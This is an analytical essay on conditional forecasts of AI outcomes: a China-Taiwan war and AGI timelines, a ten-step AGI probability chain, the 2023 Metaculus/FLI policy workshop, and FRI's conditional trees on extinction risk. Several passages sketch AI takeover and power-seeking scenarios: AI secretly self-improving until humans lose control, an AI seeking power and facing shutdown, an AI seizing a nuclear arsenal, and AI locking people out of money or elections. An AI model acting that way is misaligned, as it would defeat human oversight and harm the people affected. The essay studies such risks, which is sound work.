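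The creator could compare the forecast just before the invasion with the forecast a month later. That would leave less time for other news to affect the forecast, but it would record what forecasters believed in the first weeks of the war, not the war's actual effect. A commenter on the market points out that nobody can observe the world in which the war didn't happen. If the aim is to collect beliefs about both worlds, the creator can use a pair of conditional questions now, without waiting for an invasion.

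### What Metaculus asks about Taiwan

Metaculus' question series *The Taiwan Tinderbox* (2024) seems a suitable place for such a pair. It runs from March 2024 to February 2050 and covers tension between the United States and China, nuclear risk and the supply of frontier AI chips. Metaculus wrote the questions with advice from nuclear specialists, including James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and from AI governance experts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

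In one question in the series, Metaculus asked whether attack or sabotage would make TSMC lose large numbers of wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, before mid-2027. In October 2024 forecasters gave a 28% chance of losing 10,000 wafers in a month, 16% of losing 30,000 in a month, and 14% of losing 300,000 in a year. The question covers the effect of war on chip production but not how lost production would affect progress toward AGI.

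The series also includes a question on whether China will invade, which the Metaculus user casens (2022) had opened two years earlier. In late 2025, the 90 forecasters on a related question gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade starting before 2030 and a 70% chance of one starting before 2035. A long blockade could cut off chip exports without an invasion. A pair conditioned on "China invades" would count that outcome in its "no invasion" branch, and so understate the harm an invasion would do to AI.

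In one of the series' conditional pairs, Metaculus asks for the chance of an invasion depending on whether China renounces the use of force. The 19 forecasters gave 10% if it does and 41% if it doesn't. Most of that gap probably reflects what a renunciation would reveal about China's intentions, rather than the effect of the announcement itself.

Another Metaculus pair asks whether China will control half of Taiwan by 2050. Ten forecasters gave 70% if China invades and 11% if it doesn't. This gap is closer to a causal effect, because invading is a way of taking control. But China would be more likely to invade when it expected to win, so an invasion at a time China didn't choose would probably succeed less than 70% of the time.

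Neither pair has AI as its outcome. The question that comes closest to linking war and AI progress is Manifold's *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030, what will FLOP/s per dollar*, which compares how much computing a dollar will buy ten years after an invasion with how much it bought before. Its five traders, a small number, gave a 19% chance that computing would be no cheaper than before the invasion and a 29% chance that it would be more than eight times cheaper. The middle of their distribution was a two- to fourfold improvement.

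Estimating the effect of a war from this answer requires the same forecast for a world without one, which the market doesn't include. If computing per dollar doubled every two and a half years in peacetime, it would improve 16-fold in ten years, and the traders' answer would imply a large loss from the war. If it doubled every five years, it would improve only fourfold, and the war would seem to make little difference.

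*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, includes a paired question on how much less computing a dollar would buy at several dates after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan than it would without one. This question gets one star out of three for importance, while the plain question of whether China will invade gets two. For questions that are hard to settle, the list suggests a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best estimate.

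### Does AI progress make the war more likely?

Even a pair on war and AGI would show the war's effect only if the war were close to an exogenous event.

Most of the reasons for expecting a war are old or concern Chinese politics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list several. Chinese officials call unification the greatest national interest. Xi Jinping has ordered the armed forces to be capable of taking Taiwan by 2027, and he is entering his seventies, which makes his behaviour harder to predict. In an online survey from 2020 and 2021, 55% of Chinese respondents supported a war of unification, though only after other options had failed. If AGI is due around 2032 and there is a one in three chance of an invasion before 2030, the war could easily come first, and the leaders who decided on it might have given AGI little thought.

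The same authors also argue that AI progress would make war more likely. If an American company were close to AGI, or were making it cheap, other powers could expect to lose export markets and military standing, and would have little time to act. China or Russia might then attack American AI companies or the United States itself. AI could also upset the balance of power by giving one side better weapons. On this view, the outbreak of a war would be some evidence that AGI is near.

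An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a pair. It reuses the two equally likely worlds from the earlier timelines example, with a war in place of the pause. The war lowers the chance of AGI by 2035 from 80% to 50% in the fast world and from 20% to 10% in the slow one. The overall chance of war is 20% in both rows of the table, which differ only in how that chance is split between the two worlds.

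| | Chance of war if AI is fast | Chance of war if AI is slow | AGI by 2035 if war | AGI by 2035 if no war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War unrelated to AI | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| AI race raises the risk | 30% | 10% | 40% | 46% |

In both rows, starting a war in every future would lower the chance of AGI from 50% to 30%. The two forecasts in the first pair differ by all 20 points, but those in the second differ by only six. Forecasters who believe in a dangerous AI race should therefore give paired forecasts that are closer together, even if they agree with everyone else about what a war would do to chip factories. Someone who saw only the two pairs might conclude that the forecasters disagreed about the factories.

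Where chips are made could also influence the decision to go to war. Once companies have built enough chip factories outside Taiwan, the United States might be less willing to defend the island, and China might expect to lose less by attacking. War would then be more likely in the futures where it would do the least harm to AI, so a pair of conditional forecasts would again understate the effect of a war today.

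The forecasts offer a little evidence on the timing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders record a Metaculus forecast of 29% in May 2023 for an invasion by 2030. Three years later, the Manifold market that uses the same Metaculus question was at 32%, although the time remaining had fallen from about six and a half years to three and a half. Taken literally, these forecasts imply that the risk per year roughly doubled, from about 5% to 11%. AI progressed rapidly over this period, but the 2027 military target also drew closer, and the two forecasts come from different groups of people, so they can't show which of these raised the risk.

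A shorter deadline would help, because the causes of a war that starts within the next year are mostly in place already, and forecasters know roughly how fast AI is progressing now. A war in 2040 might be connected with AI in almost any way.

### Ten conditional probabilities for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the probability of *transformative AGI* by 2043. They define it as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they take to mean under $25 an hour. They break the estimate into ten steps, one of which concerns war. For each step they estimate the probability of success given that the earlier steps have succeeded, then multiply the ten probabilities. They give a second set of estimates for 2100.

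| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
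| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All steps | 0.4% | 41% |

The first five steps for 2043 multiply to

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.0106

and the five derailment steps to

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.377

The product of the two is 0.0040, or 0.4%. The derailments reduce the answer by a factor of about 2.7, while the technical and industrial steps reduce it by a factor of 94. If war were impossible, the answer would be 0.57%. If no derailment were possible, it would be 1.06%, still far below the 10% to 45% that the contest's judges had given before reading the entries. A reader who disagrees with the paper's conclusion could start with the 16% estimate for the step on the cost of running AGI.

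For the war step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40% chance of severe war by 2042 in a world heading for transformative AGI, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past 2042. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war derails AGI.

The evidence for the 40% estimate is weaker than its length suggests. The authors cite a range of 36% to 71% for a Chinese attack within 15 years. The lower figure extends six superforecasters' five-year forecast of a conflict with at least 100 deaths, which need not be a severe war. The upper figure comes from polls of international relations experts. On average, about 8% of them predicted a conflict in the coming year, and the authors treat that share as an annual probability. They present the range as a rough guide and lean towards lower numbers, about 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They raise their estimate to 40% because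 they expect AGI progress to make war more likely.

That adjustment makes it possible to calculate a conditional pair from the paper. Suppose the overall chance of severe war is 30%, rising to 40% in worlds on course for AGI, and that war doesn't affect the other derailments. The chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is then about 0.19% if there is a severe war and 0.49% if there isn't, a ratio of 2.6. If an outside intervention started or prevented the war, the chances would be 0.14% and 0.57%, a ratio of four. The first ratio is smaller because the paper assumes that progress toward AGI makes war more likely, which partly masks war's effect on the chance of AGI.

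### Objections to the chain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying many numbers below one nearly always gives a small result. They mention a famous failure from 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, but a candidate who had survived five stages would have had a much better than 50% chance at the sixth.

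Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each probability takes account of all the earlier successes. But people tend to estimate each step from the world as they see it now. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten steps, and that half of all possible worlds are favourable, with a 90% chance of success at each step, while the other half are unfavourable, with a 25% chance at each. Estimated separately, each step has a 57.5% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.4%, the same as the paper's answer. But the true chance of completing all ten is 17%, nearly all of it in the favourable worlds. A careful forecaster would start at 57.5% and raise her estimates to 76%, 85% and 89% over the next three steps, because each success would be evidence that she was in a favourable world.

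Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did make such adjustments. Their estimates for chip factories, power plants and cheap computing are much higher than they would be for a world not heading for AGI. They also adjusted some estimates downward because they think such a world has more regulation and war. Anyone who believes that two steps always succeed or fail together can keep the estimate for the less likely one and set the other to 100%. As a further check, they give a result of 41% for 2100. This shows that the method can produce a high number from high inputs, but it is not evidence that the inputs for 2043 are right.

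The adjustment seems incomplete at the war step. This step assumes that the world has already expanded chip production massively, at a far faster pace than today, and many of the new factories would presumably be outside Taiwan. Yet the case for a 75% chance that a severe war causes serious delay rests on Taiwan's share of production in 2019 and TSMC's hold on AI chips in 2023. If that chance were only 40%, the war step would rise from 70% to 84%, and the final answer from 0.40% to 0.48%. The correction barely affects the paper's conclusion, but it would matter a great deal for predicting the effects of a war.

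A related objection is that other companies, mainly Samsung and Intel, also make advanced chips, and TSMC itself has been building in Arizona. The paper's authors agree that production would move to these alternatives, but they expect this to take years because rival factories would have no spare capacity, engineers would have to adapt each chip design to a new manufacturing process, and AI companies would be bidding against Apple. Their model counts a delay of a few years as a derailment because they think that transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, will probably come close to that date. They advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to use substantially lower estimates of the derailment risks.

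Critics also argue that the chain leaves out alternative routes. Progress on some steps can make up for others. For example, very efficient algorithms might make a massive increase in chips unnecessary. The paper partly allows for this by considering a wide range of computing needs, from about 100,000 wafers to a billion, in its 46% estimate for chips and power. The authors say they generally chose steps broad enough to cover many routes, and that their only firm assumption is that AGI will run on ordinary semiconductor chips.

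The chain has no step for events that would bring AGI closer. It includes war only as a possible derailment, although the creator of *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* took seriously the possibility that military research would outweigh the chip shortage. Suppose a wartime crash programme, a race between governments or an investment boom put 2% of the worlds not heading for transformative AGI by 2043 on course for it. The answer would rise from 0.4% to about 2.4%. The authors could fairly respond that, on their estimates, most of those worlds miss the deadline by decades, so even a very large programme would rarely be enough. But when the answer is as low as 0.4%, a small chance of acceleration affects it more than the whole risk of war.

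## The 2023 Metaculus and Future of Life Institute workshop on AI policy

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held AI Pathways, a two-day workshop to compare AI policies. Aldred (2023) writes in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* that the aim was to identify the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. FLI is a nonprofit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. About 20 people took part. Some were specialists in AI or AI policy, and others were Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus hires for their track record.

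### From scenarios to questions

The organizers began with four descriptions of the world in 2030. These differed in how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it (takeoff speed) and in whether companies and countries cooperate or compete. A fast takeoff could also leave one system far ahead of all others.

- *The Pause Perdures.* Society could build AI well beyond GPT-4, the leading model of the time, but has decided against it, and laws and institutions enforce the limit.
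- *Gatekeeper.* A multinational organization controls a single, arguably superintelligent system and supports a global agreement that prevents rivals.
- *Accelerando, Diminuendo.* Competing companies build many powerful systems, and people hand over more and more decisions to them. By 2030 the human population is falling sharply, though few people know it.
- *Crash on Takeoff.* A company secretly uses an AI system to improve itself. Humans lose control in 2029 and are extinct by 2030.

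Experts then named developments that would make each scenario more likely, and the group ranked them. For the twenty or so most important, the organizers and experts looked for US government policies, or joint actions by the leading AI companies, that might make a difference, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one Pro Forecaster answered the questions. FRI instead draws the questions for its conditional trees from structured interviews.

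Most of the questions were of two kinds. Some asked for the chance of a policy, such as limits on computing power, with and without an earlier event, such as an AI disaster that serves as a warning. Others asked for the chance of a later development, such as AI that improves itself, with and without a policy. The two kinds could in principle form a chain from a warning to a policy to its result. But Aldred reports no forecasts of the four scenarios, so the chain can't be used to calculate how much a policy would change the chance of *Crash on Takeoff*.

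### The published pairs

Aldred reports four conditional pairs. All the figures are medians.

| Condition | Outcome | If it happens | If it doesn't | Chance of condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate AI catastrophe by 2025 | US compute restrictions by 2025 | 30% | 10% | not given |
| API restrictions by 2027 | Recursive self-improvement | 67% | 90% | 7% |
| API restrictions and export controls by 2027 | Recursive self-improvement | 60% | 90% | 5% |
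| Compute restrictions | More than ten actors at the frontier in 2030 | 68% | 51% | 15% by 2027 |

Aldred doesn't label the figures in the last pair, "51% vs 68%". But he reports that participants expected compute restrictions to increase the number of frontier companies, so 68% must be the forecast with restrictions.

Participants repeatedly argued that a disaster would build support for policies that seemed politically impossible in 2023. On that reasoning, the gap between 30% and 10% is mostly the disaster's effect on compute limits. But a disaster counted as a "moderate catastrophe" only if it led a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. A disaster that every government ignored would not count, so the condition partly selects for worlds where officials were already paying attention to AI.

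A public pair of questions shows a similar pattern over a longer period. In Metaculus' *Human/Machine Intelligence Parity by 2040?*, 52 forecasters put the chance of US compute restrictions before 2050 at 30% if AI matches human intelligence by 2040 and 15% if it does not.

The workshop's first pair also affects how to read the last one. If the overall chance of compute restrictions by 2025 was 15%, the first pair's two branches imply a 25% chance of a moderate catastrophe. Half of the futures with restrictions would then have had a catastrophe, compared with about a fifth of the futures without. A pair conditioned on compute restrictions therefore compares futures where catastrophes are more common with futures where they are less common, which is the common-cause problem described earlier for a pause.

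**Self-improving agents.** Shortly before the workshop, programmers had released Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, programs that call a language model repeatedly to plan and carry out a task. The forecasts of 90% and 67% were about whether such an agent would improve its own "wrapper", the program around the model. They are less alarming than they look, because this is a much weaker event than the runaway self-improvement in *Crash on Takeoff*. Workshop participants gave only a 2% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030.

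An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a model. The proposed API restrictions would stop agents from sending the requests they need to improve themselves. The export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to release the weights of a language model above a certain level of power. The two policies complement each other, because a developer who can download a powerful model can run it without using a company's API.

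The published numbers fit this argument. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance and both policies together a 5% chance, which leaves 2% for API restrictions alone. If x is the chance of self-improvement in those remaining futures, then

0.67 = (5/7) × 0.60 + (2/7) × x

and x is about 85%. API restrictions without export controls would thus go with a drop of only five points, from 90% to 85%. This is a rough figure, since changing the 67% by two points changes x by seven, and the numbers are medians rather than one person's beliefs. Still, it suggests that most of the apparent benefit of API restrictions comes from worlds that also have export controls.

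Aldred concludes that raising the chance of API restrictions could have a high impact for anyone worried about self-improving agents. But even if the whole 23-point gap is due to the policy, raising the chance of restrictions from 7% to 17% would lower the chance of self-improvement by only 2.3 points. The gap could also understate or overstate the policy's effect. A government might restrict APIs because agents had begun to improve themselves, which would raise the 67%, or restrictions might come mainly in worlds where companies were already careful, which would lower it.

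**The number of frontier actors.** Participants reasoned that a limit on computing power would prevent the top companies from pulling ahead, so more rivals could keep up. Aldred's definition of the frontier may account for part of the increase. He counts an actor as at the forefront of transformative AI (AI with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution) if its training run used at least a tenth of the computing power of the run that produced such AI. If the same rule applied to the pair, a cap could add actors without any of them making progress. For example, if the leader uses 30 times as much computing power as the eleventh-largest developer, a cap that cuts the leader's run to a fifth of its size would bring the smaller developer within the tenfold limit.

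The pair is also hard to reconcile with another forecast from the workshop. Participants' median estimate was four actors at the forefront of transformative AI, with quartiles of two and seven. That implies at most about a 25% chance of more than ten, yet both branches of the pair are above 50%. Different people may have answered the two questions, and the pair was about 2030, while the other estimate had no fixed year. Without an explanation from the organizers, the 17-point difference is more informative than either percentage.

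### The policy conclusions

Participants were most optimistic about API restrictions and export controls on models, although Aldred notes that export controls could hamper open-source developers. The workshop's case for compute restrictions relies more on discussion than on numbers. The group that studied these restrictions agreed that the benefit of slower AI progress would probably outweigh the harm from a more crowded race, but Aldred reports no forecast of how much the restrictions would slow progress.

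The participants doubted that governments would adopt any of these policies soon. Besides the figures in the table, they gave a 15% chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026, and a 7% chance that it would enforce firmware that tracks how chips are used by 2028. They gave a 16% chance of a treaty between the United States and China by 2030 on mutual transparency about large training runs. They were less pessimistic about companies, giving a 50% chance that three of the largest AI labs would jointly commit to limiting development or deployment before 2027.

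The most favourable results in the table are for the two least likely conditions, the branches that forecasters have least reason to think about.

### A pause that begins with blackmail

*The Pause Perdures* includes a story of how a pause could come about. In this scenario, OpenAI releases GPT-5 in mid-2025. The next year, terrorists use a model of similar ability to hack email accounts and cameras, collect compromising material on politicians in five countries, and fabricate more of it. Many politicians resign, several kill themselves, and someone assassinates another. An Interpol task force uncovers the operation, and the publicity turns governments towards a pause.

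The United States then promotes a treaty that bans training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. China resists at first but joins in return for access to AI chips. New chips can be tracked centrally and shut down remotely.

In the only scenario where a pause lasts, a crisis causes it. The scenario also assumes that China is at least five years behind and that only three corporate groups and the US government can build a model as capable as GPT-5. Both conditions are favourable and unrelated to the treaty. A forecaster who pictured this scenario when estimating the risk of AI "if there is a pause" would be including the effects of the blackmail, the Chinese lag and the small number of developers. A pause imposed without these conditions might not last.

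### Five or six answers to each question

On average, only five or six people answered each question. Aldred warns readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative and describes them as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that further evidence or discussion could easily change them.

A simple calculation supports the warning. If five people are a random sample from a larger pool of suitable experts, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five are on the same side of the pool's median, so one would need the full range of their answers to be about 94% confident of including that median. Aldred publishes only the middle answer. The participants also weren't a random sample, since they had agreed to attend a workshop on reducing AI risk that an advocate of a pause had helped to organize.

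The difference between the two forecasts in a pair may be more reliable than either forecast alone. If the same five people answered both branches, a generally pessimistic person would raise both numbers and leave the difference about the same. But the five had spent two days discussing the same scenarios and hearing the same arguments about warnings, so their agreement on the direction of an effect is weaker evidence than agreement among five people who had formed their opinions independently.

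### What has happened since 2023

The US government had not committed to compute restrictions by 1 January 2025, so Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training* resolved No for that period. Whether a moderate catastrophe happened before then is open to interpretation, because the workshop's definition sets no minimum amount of damage. If one did, the 30% forecast has a Brier score of 0.09, and if none did, the 10% forecast has a score of 0.01. A single result is very weak evidence of the forecasters' skill.

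Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* is a public question pair with a similar policy as its condition, and one of its branches can also no longer be resolved. Twelve forecasters estimated when AI systems would be able to develop AI software. Their median date was July 2028 with restrictions and April 2027 without. The condition wasn't met, so Metaculus annulled the branch with restrictions, and nobody will find out whether they would have caused a 15-month delay.

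The forecast on reporting looks too low. In October 2023, five months after Aldred's report, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. No AI disaster came first, so this policy did not depend on the kind of warning event that workshop participants had often discussed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and on the same day Metaculus annulled *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), a question about whether the government would find that a model had passed this threshold.

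Export controls from January 2025 came closest to fulfilling a policy condition. Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* describes them as covering advanced chips and the weights of AI models above certain thresholds. But they exempted models with openly published weights, which the workshop's version would have banned above a set level, and they did not restrict APIs. The market resolved No, meaning the Trump administration did not keep the controls' core elements through July 2025. The controls therefore do not test the 60% forecast.

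The forecasts about agents are also hard to check. The Metaculus question *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (NMorrison, 2023) had a deadline two months away. The community gave it a 1% chance, and it resolved No. Aldred states no deadline for the workshop's 90% forecast, so neither this result nor a No by any later date would count against it.

Several assumptions in the blackmail story have turned out to be wrong. It placed all the leading companies in democracies, but Metaculus resolved PeterWildeford (2023), *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?*, as Yes in September 2023. It also assumed that the United States would heavily restrict China's access to cloud computing. will_aldred (2024), *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute*, asked whether such limits would come before 2025, and Metaculus resolved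 it as No. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* describes highly capable open-source models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba that became popular internationally in 2025, and a US decision that December to allow sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China. Offering chips in return for compliance with a treaty would therefore be a weaker incentive now.

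Aldred announced a series of workshops, with the next due in June 2023, but there seems to be no published report of a second. The closest successor is Threshold 2030, a two-day conference that Metaculus and the research group Convergence Analysis hosted in Boston in October 2024 with funding from FLI. According to *Conference Report* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), the conference brought together 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters to assess how AI might affect the economy by 2030.

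## The conditional-trees study of AI risk

The Metaculus and FLI workshop began with four stories about 2030 and produced questions about how each might come true. In FRI's conditional-trees study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, researchers instead began by asking experts which events in the coming decades would make them more worried about AI. They turned the answers into forecasting questions, then asked forecasters how much each event would change their minds. They used the forecasts mainly to rank the questions.

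For the ultimate question, extinction means that AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000. This includes deaths that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year, so a plague that people engineered with AI's help could count.

### From an interview to a question

FRI interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Three were superforecasters and 21 were experts, most of them in AI safety, AI governance or machine learning. FRI found the experts through its own contacts and its funder's. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

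Each interviewee first gave a forecast for the ultimate question. The interviewer then asked for an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by a nearer date, often 2030, and would raise the forecast as much as possible. After brainstorming, the interviewee chose the best candidate and gave a new forecast assuming it had happened. They repeated this for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070, which produced a path of increasingly bad news. Interviewees whose forecasts were already very high looked for good news instead. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions.

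The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events despite the 10% rule. When FRI's staff turned the ideas into questions, they sometimes lowered a threshold or dropped a requirement to make the event more likely.

One expert, for example, imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of life, followed by a feeble official response. FRI's version, called "administrative disempowerment", leaves out the response and requires only that one of five events happen by 2030. In one, AI systems keep 1% of a country's population from their money for a year. In another, they keep 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from taking part in a national election. The other three concern travel, internet access, and housing or jobs.

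FRI counts 75 questions from the interviews, although its list marks about 15 of them as not completed. Eight superforecasters rated the questions, taking about a minute on each. Five of FRI's staff and collaborators, standing in for the worried experts, picked the questions they thought those experts would value. FRI chose a shortlist using both sets of answers and, as a check, added two questions drawn at random from the bottom half.

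Participants in the main survey had about 20 minutes per question. Eight superforecasters answered every question on the shortlist. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each, so only four to six experts rated any one question. A follow-up survey of seven of the superforecasters brought the total to 13 tree questions and ten popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold. FRI chose the popular questions largely by how many people had forecast or traded on them, and excluded questions directly about human extinction.

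### Value of information, worked by hand

*Value of information* (VOI) measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to an indicator question to change her forecast of the ultimate question. She supplies P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), where U is extinction and C is the indicator event. The averaging rule for conditional pairs then gives P(U|not C).

The size of a change from an old forecast p to a new forecast q is

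D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q is the right forecast, it equals the number of points she can expect to gain, under a logarithmic score, by reporting q instead of p. VOI is the average gain over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 2%. She thinks administrative disempowerment is 20% likely, and would raise her forecast to 6% if it happened. Her forecast if it doesn't happen must then be 1%, because 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. The two changes are

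D(0.06, 0.02) = 0.06 × ln(3) + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.98) = 0.0267

D(0.01, 0.02) = 0.01 × ln(0.5) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.0031

and so

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0267 + 0.8 × 0.0031 = 0.0078

That number means little alone. The most informative question possible would settle U completely, and its VOI equals the entropy of her forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty:

maximum VOI = −0.02 × ln(0.02) − 0.98 × ln(0.98) = 0.0980

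Dividing the first figure by the second gives 8%, the *percentage of maximum VOI*. She expects the answer about disempowerment to remove 8% of her uncertainty about extinction.

Suppose she also considers an AI system seizing a nuclear arsenal. This would raise her forecast from 2% to 50%, but she gives it a chance of only 1 in 1,000. By the score's measure, the change is nearly 50 times as large as the one from 2% to 6%, but the event is 200 times less likely than disempowerment. She expects it not to happen, and in that case she learns almost nothing. The question scores 1.3% of the maximum, or 0.13% if the chance is 1 in 10,000.

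An unlikely event can still score well if much of the forecaster's total risk lies in futures where it happens. McCaslin and colleagues report one superforecaster who gave disempowerment a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Futures with disempowerment therefore contribute 0.05% (0.5% of 10%), which is half of that person's total risk of 0.1%. The formula gives 25% of the maximum. In the nuclear arsenal example, futures where the event happens hold only a fortieth of the total risk.

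The percentage also makes it easier to compare forecasters whose starting probabilities are far apart. Someone who starts at 0.1% and makes the same proportional changes as the first forecaster, tripling or halving, has a VOI about a twentieth of hers. As a percentage of the maximum, that person's VOI is 4.8%, compared with her 8%. FRI devised the percentage after collecting the data, so no participant was trying to maximize it.

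### Tree questions against popular questions

Nine of the 13 tree questions scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten popular questions. The table shows the top five from each set.

| Event | Set | Average percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the global response barely lowers the risk of a repeat | Tree | 6.34% |
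| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Tree | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, doubles every two years to 2030 | Tree | 1.68% |
| By 2050, developers try to shut down a costly AI system because it has sought power | Tree | 1.59% |
| By 2030, experts agree that an extinction-level pathogen is feasible and may become cheap to make | Tree | 1.37% |
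| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Popular | 0.28% |
| Before 2030, an AI passes the test of human-like conversation in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor | Popular | 0.27% |
| A simulated human brain is the first human-level digital intelligence | Popular | 0.23% |
| Before 2040, a machine outscores at least two of three graduate students in an expert-set exam | Popular | 0.14% |
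| Before 2050, the United States restricts computing capacity | Popular | 0.13% |

Two of the popular questions, on AI-made films and on a language model beating a chess grandmaster, scored 0.00%.

Among questions that resolve by about 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). There were only ten later questions, and much of the tree questions' advantage came from a single question about a million deaths.

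The comparison favours the tree questions in that most of them had already passed a filter based partly on ratings by the same superforecasters, while the popular questions were chosen only for their popularity. FRI had collected 265 platform questions, and spending a minute rating each one might have identified more informative questions for the comparison. But the filter predicted the later scores poorly, so it may not have helped the tree questions much. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that the platforms weren't meant to find informative questions, since people visit them to forecast things they already find interesting.

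A better reason to value the interviews is that they covered different subjects from the platform questions. AI harms made up 20% of the topic labels for the tree questions and 7% for the platform questions. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, made up 20% and 12% respectively. One member of FRI's team compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the platform questions and found that existing questions wholly or mostly covered only two of them. This was one person's judgement, but it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of extinction.

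**Computing limits.** The question in the bottom row of the table is the closest in the comparison to one about a pause. It resolves Yes if, before 2050, any federal, state or local government in the United States legally limits the amount of computing hardware or capacity available to a person, project or company. A county's cap on the size of data centres might therefore qualify. Rules that restrict AI in other ways don't count, so a national ban on training certain models might not qualify. Because the wording is so loose, a Yes would be weak evidence about whether governments had slowed AI down.

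The experts put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, against 0.25% for the superforecasters, and the two groups valued different questions. The experts' top choice was whether the world will still have no aligned AGI by 2070, which scored 14.7% of the maximum. It scored only 0.4% among the superforecasters, and on average a Yes would have made them slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they took a Yes as a sign of a world with no AGI at all. The question resolves Yes in that safe world but also in one where AGI exists and nobody has aligned it, so the two groups may have been picturing opposite futures.

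The experts also expected to learn little from questions resolving by 2030. Across all the questions they rated, including two popular ones, these scored 0.63% on average, compared with 5.9% for later ones, a statistically significant difference (p = .043). If the experts are right, a government that waits for clear warnings may not get many this decade.

### One tree, with its probabilities

Unlike a ranking of single events, a tree needs forecasts for combinations of events. Between February and May 2024, seven of the superforecasters gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions: disempowerment, pathogens, a million deaths, and a shutdown after power-seeking. FRI averaged their forecasts and published a simpler tree that used only two of the questions.

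The tree starts with a 0.94% risk of extinction by 2100. The first fork is whether a panel of experts concludes by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are feasible. The second is whether AI kills a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffectual. The tree gives a 2.82% chance that both happen, in which case the risk is 6.21%, or 6.6 times the starting figure. If neither happens, the risk falls by about half.

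Multiplying 2.82% by 6.21% gives 0.18%, which is nearly a fifth of the forecasters' total risk estimate, even though both warnings occur in fewer than 3% of futures. Most of the risk is in the other futures, where it averages 0.79%.

In the full tree, the risk is highest if all four events happen, when it rises to 10.7 times its starting value, or about 10%. Even then, the superforecasters would on average be less worried than the experts were before any of the events. If none of the events happens, the risk falls to 0.3 times its starting value.

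The starting figure of 0.94% combines two averages that FRI calculated separately, one for the probabilities of the combinations and one for the risks within them, so it is not any one person's forecast. One participant, who had gone up to 4.2%, also has a large influence on it, since that answer would give a seven-person average of 0.6% even if the other six had answered zero.

### How much depends on one person

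The score for disempowerment depends even more on one answer. Eight superforecasters rated the question, and one of them produced the 25% in the worked example. Without that answer, the average falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, below seven of the other tree questions. Three of the eight said the event wouldn't change their forecast, and one would have become less worried. The million-deaths question also ranks first because of one strong opinion. FRI had dropped that question at the filtering stage, which ranked questions by median score, and later brought it back.

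McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean by arguing that one unusual person in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That would be more convincing if the person's view had been stable. Two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the same forecaster's answers had produced scores of 1.8% for disempowerment and 43% for the pathogen question. The pathogen score then fell to 1.2%, although FRI had rewritten that question in between.

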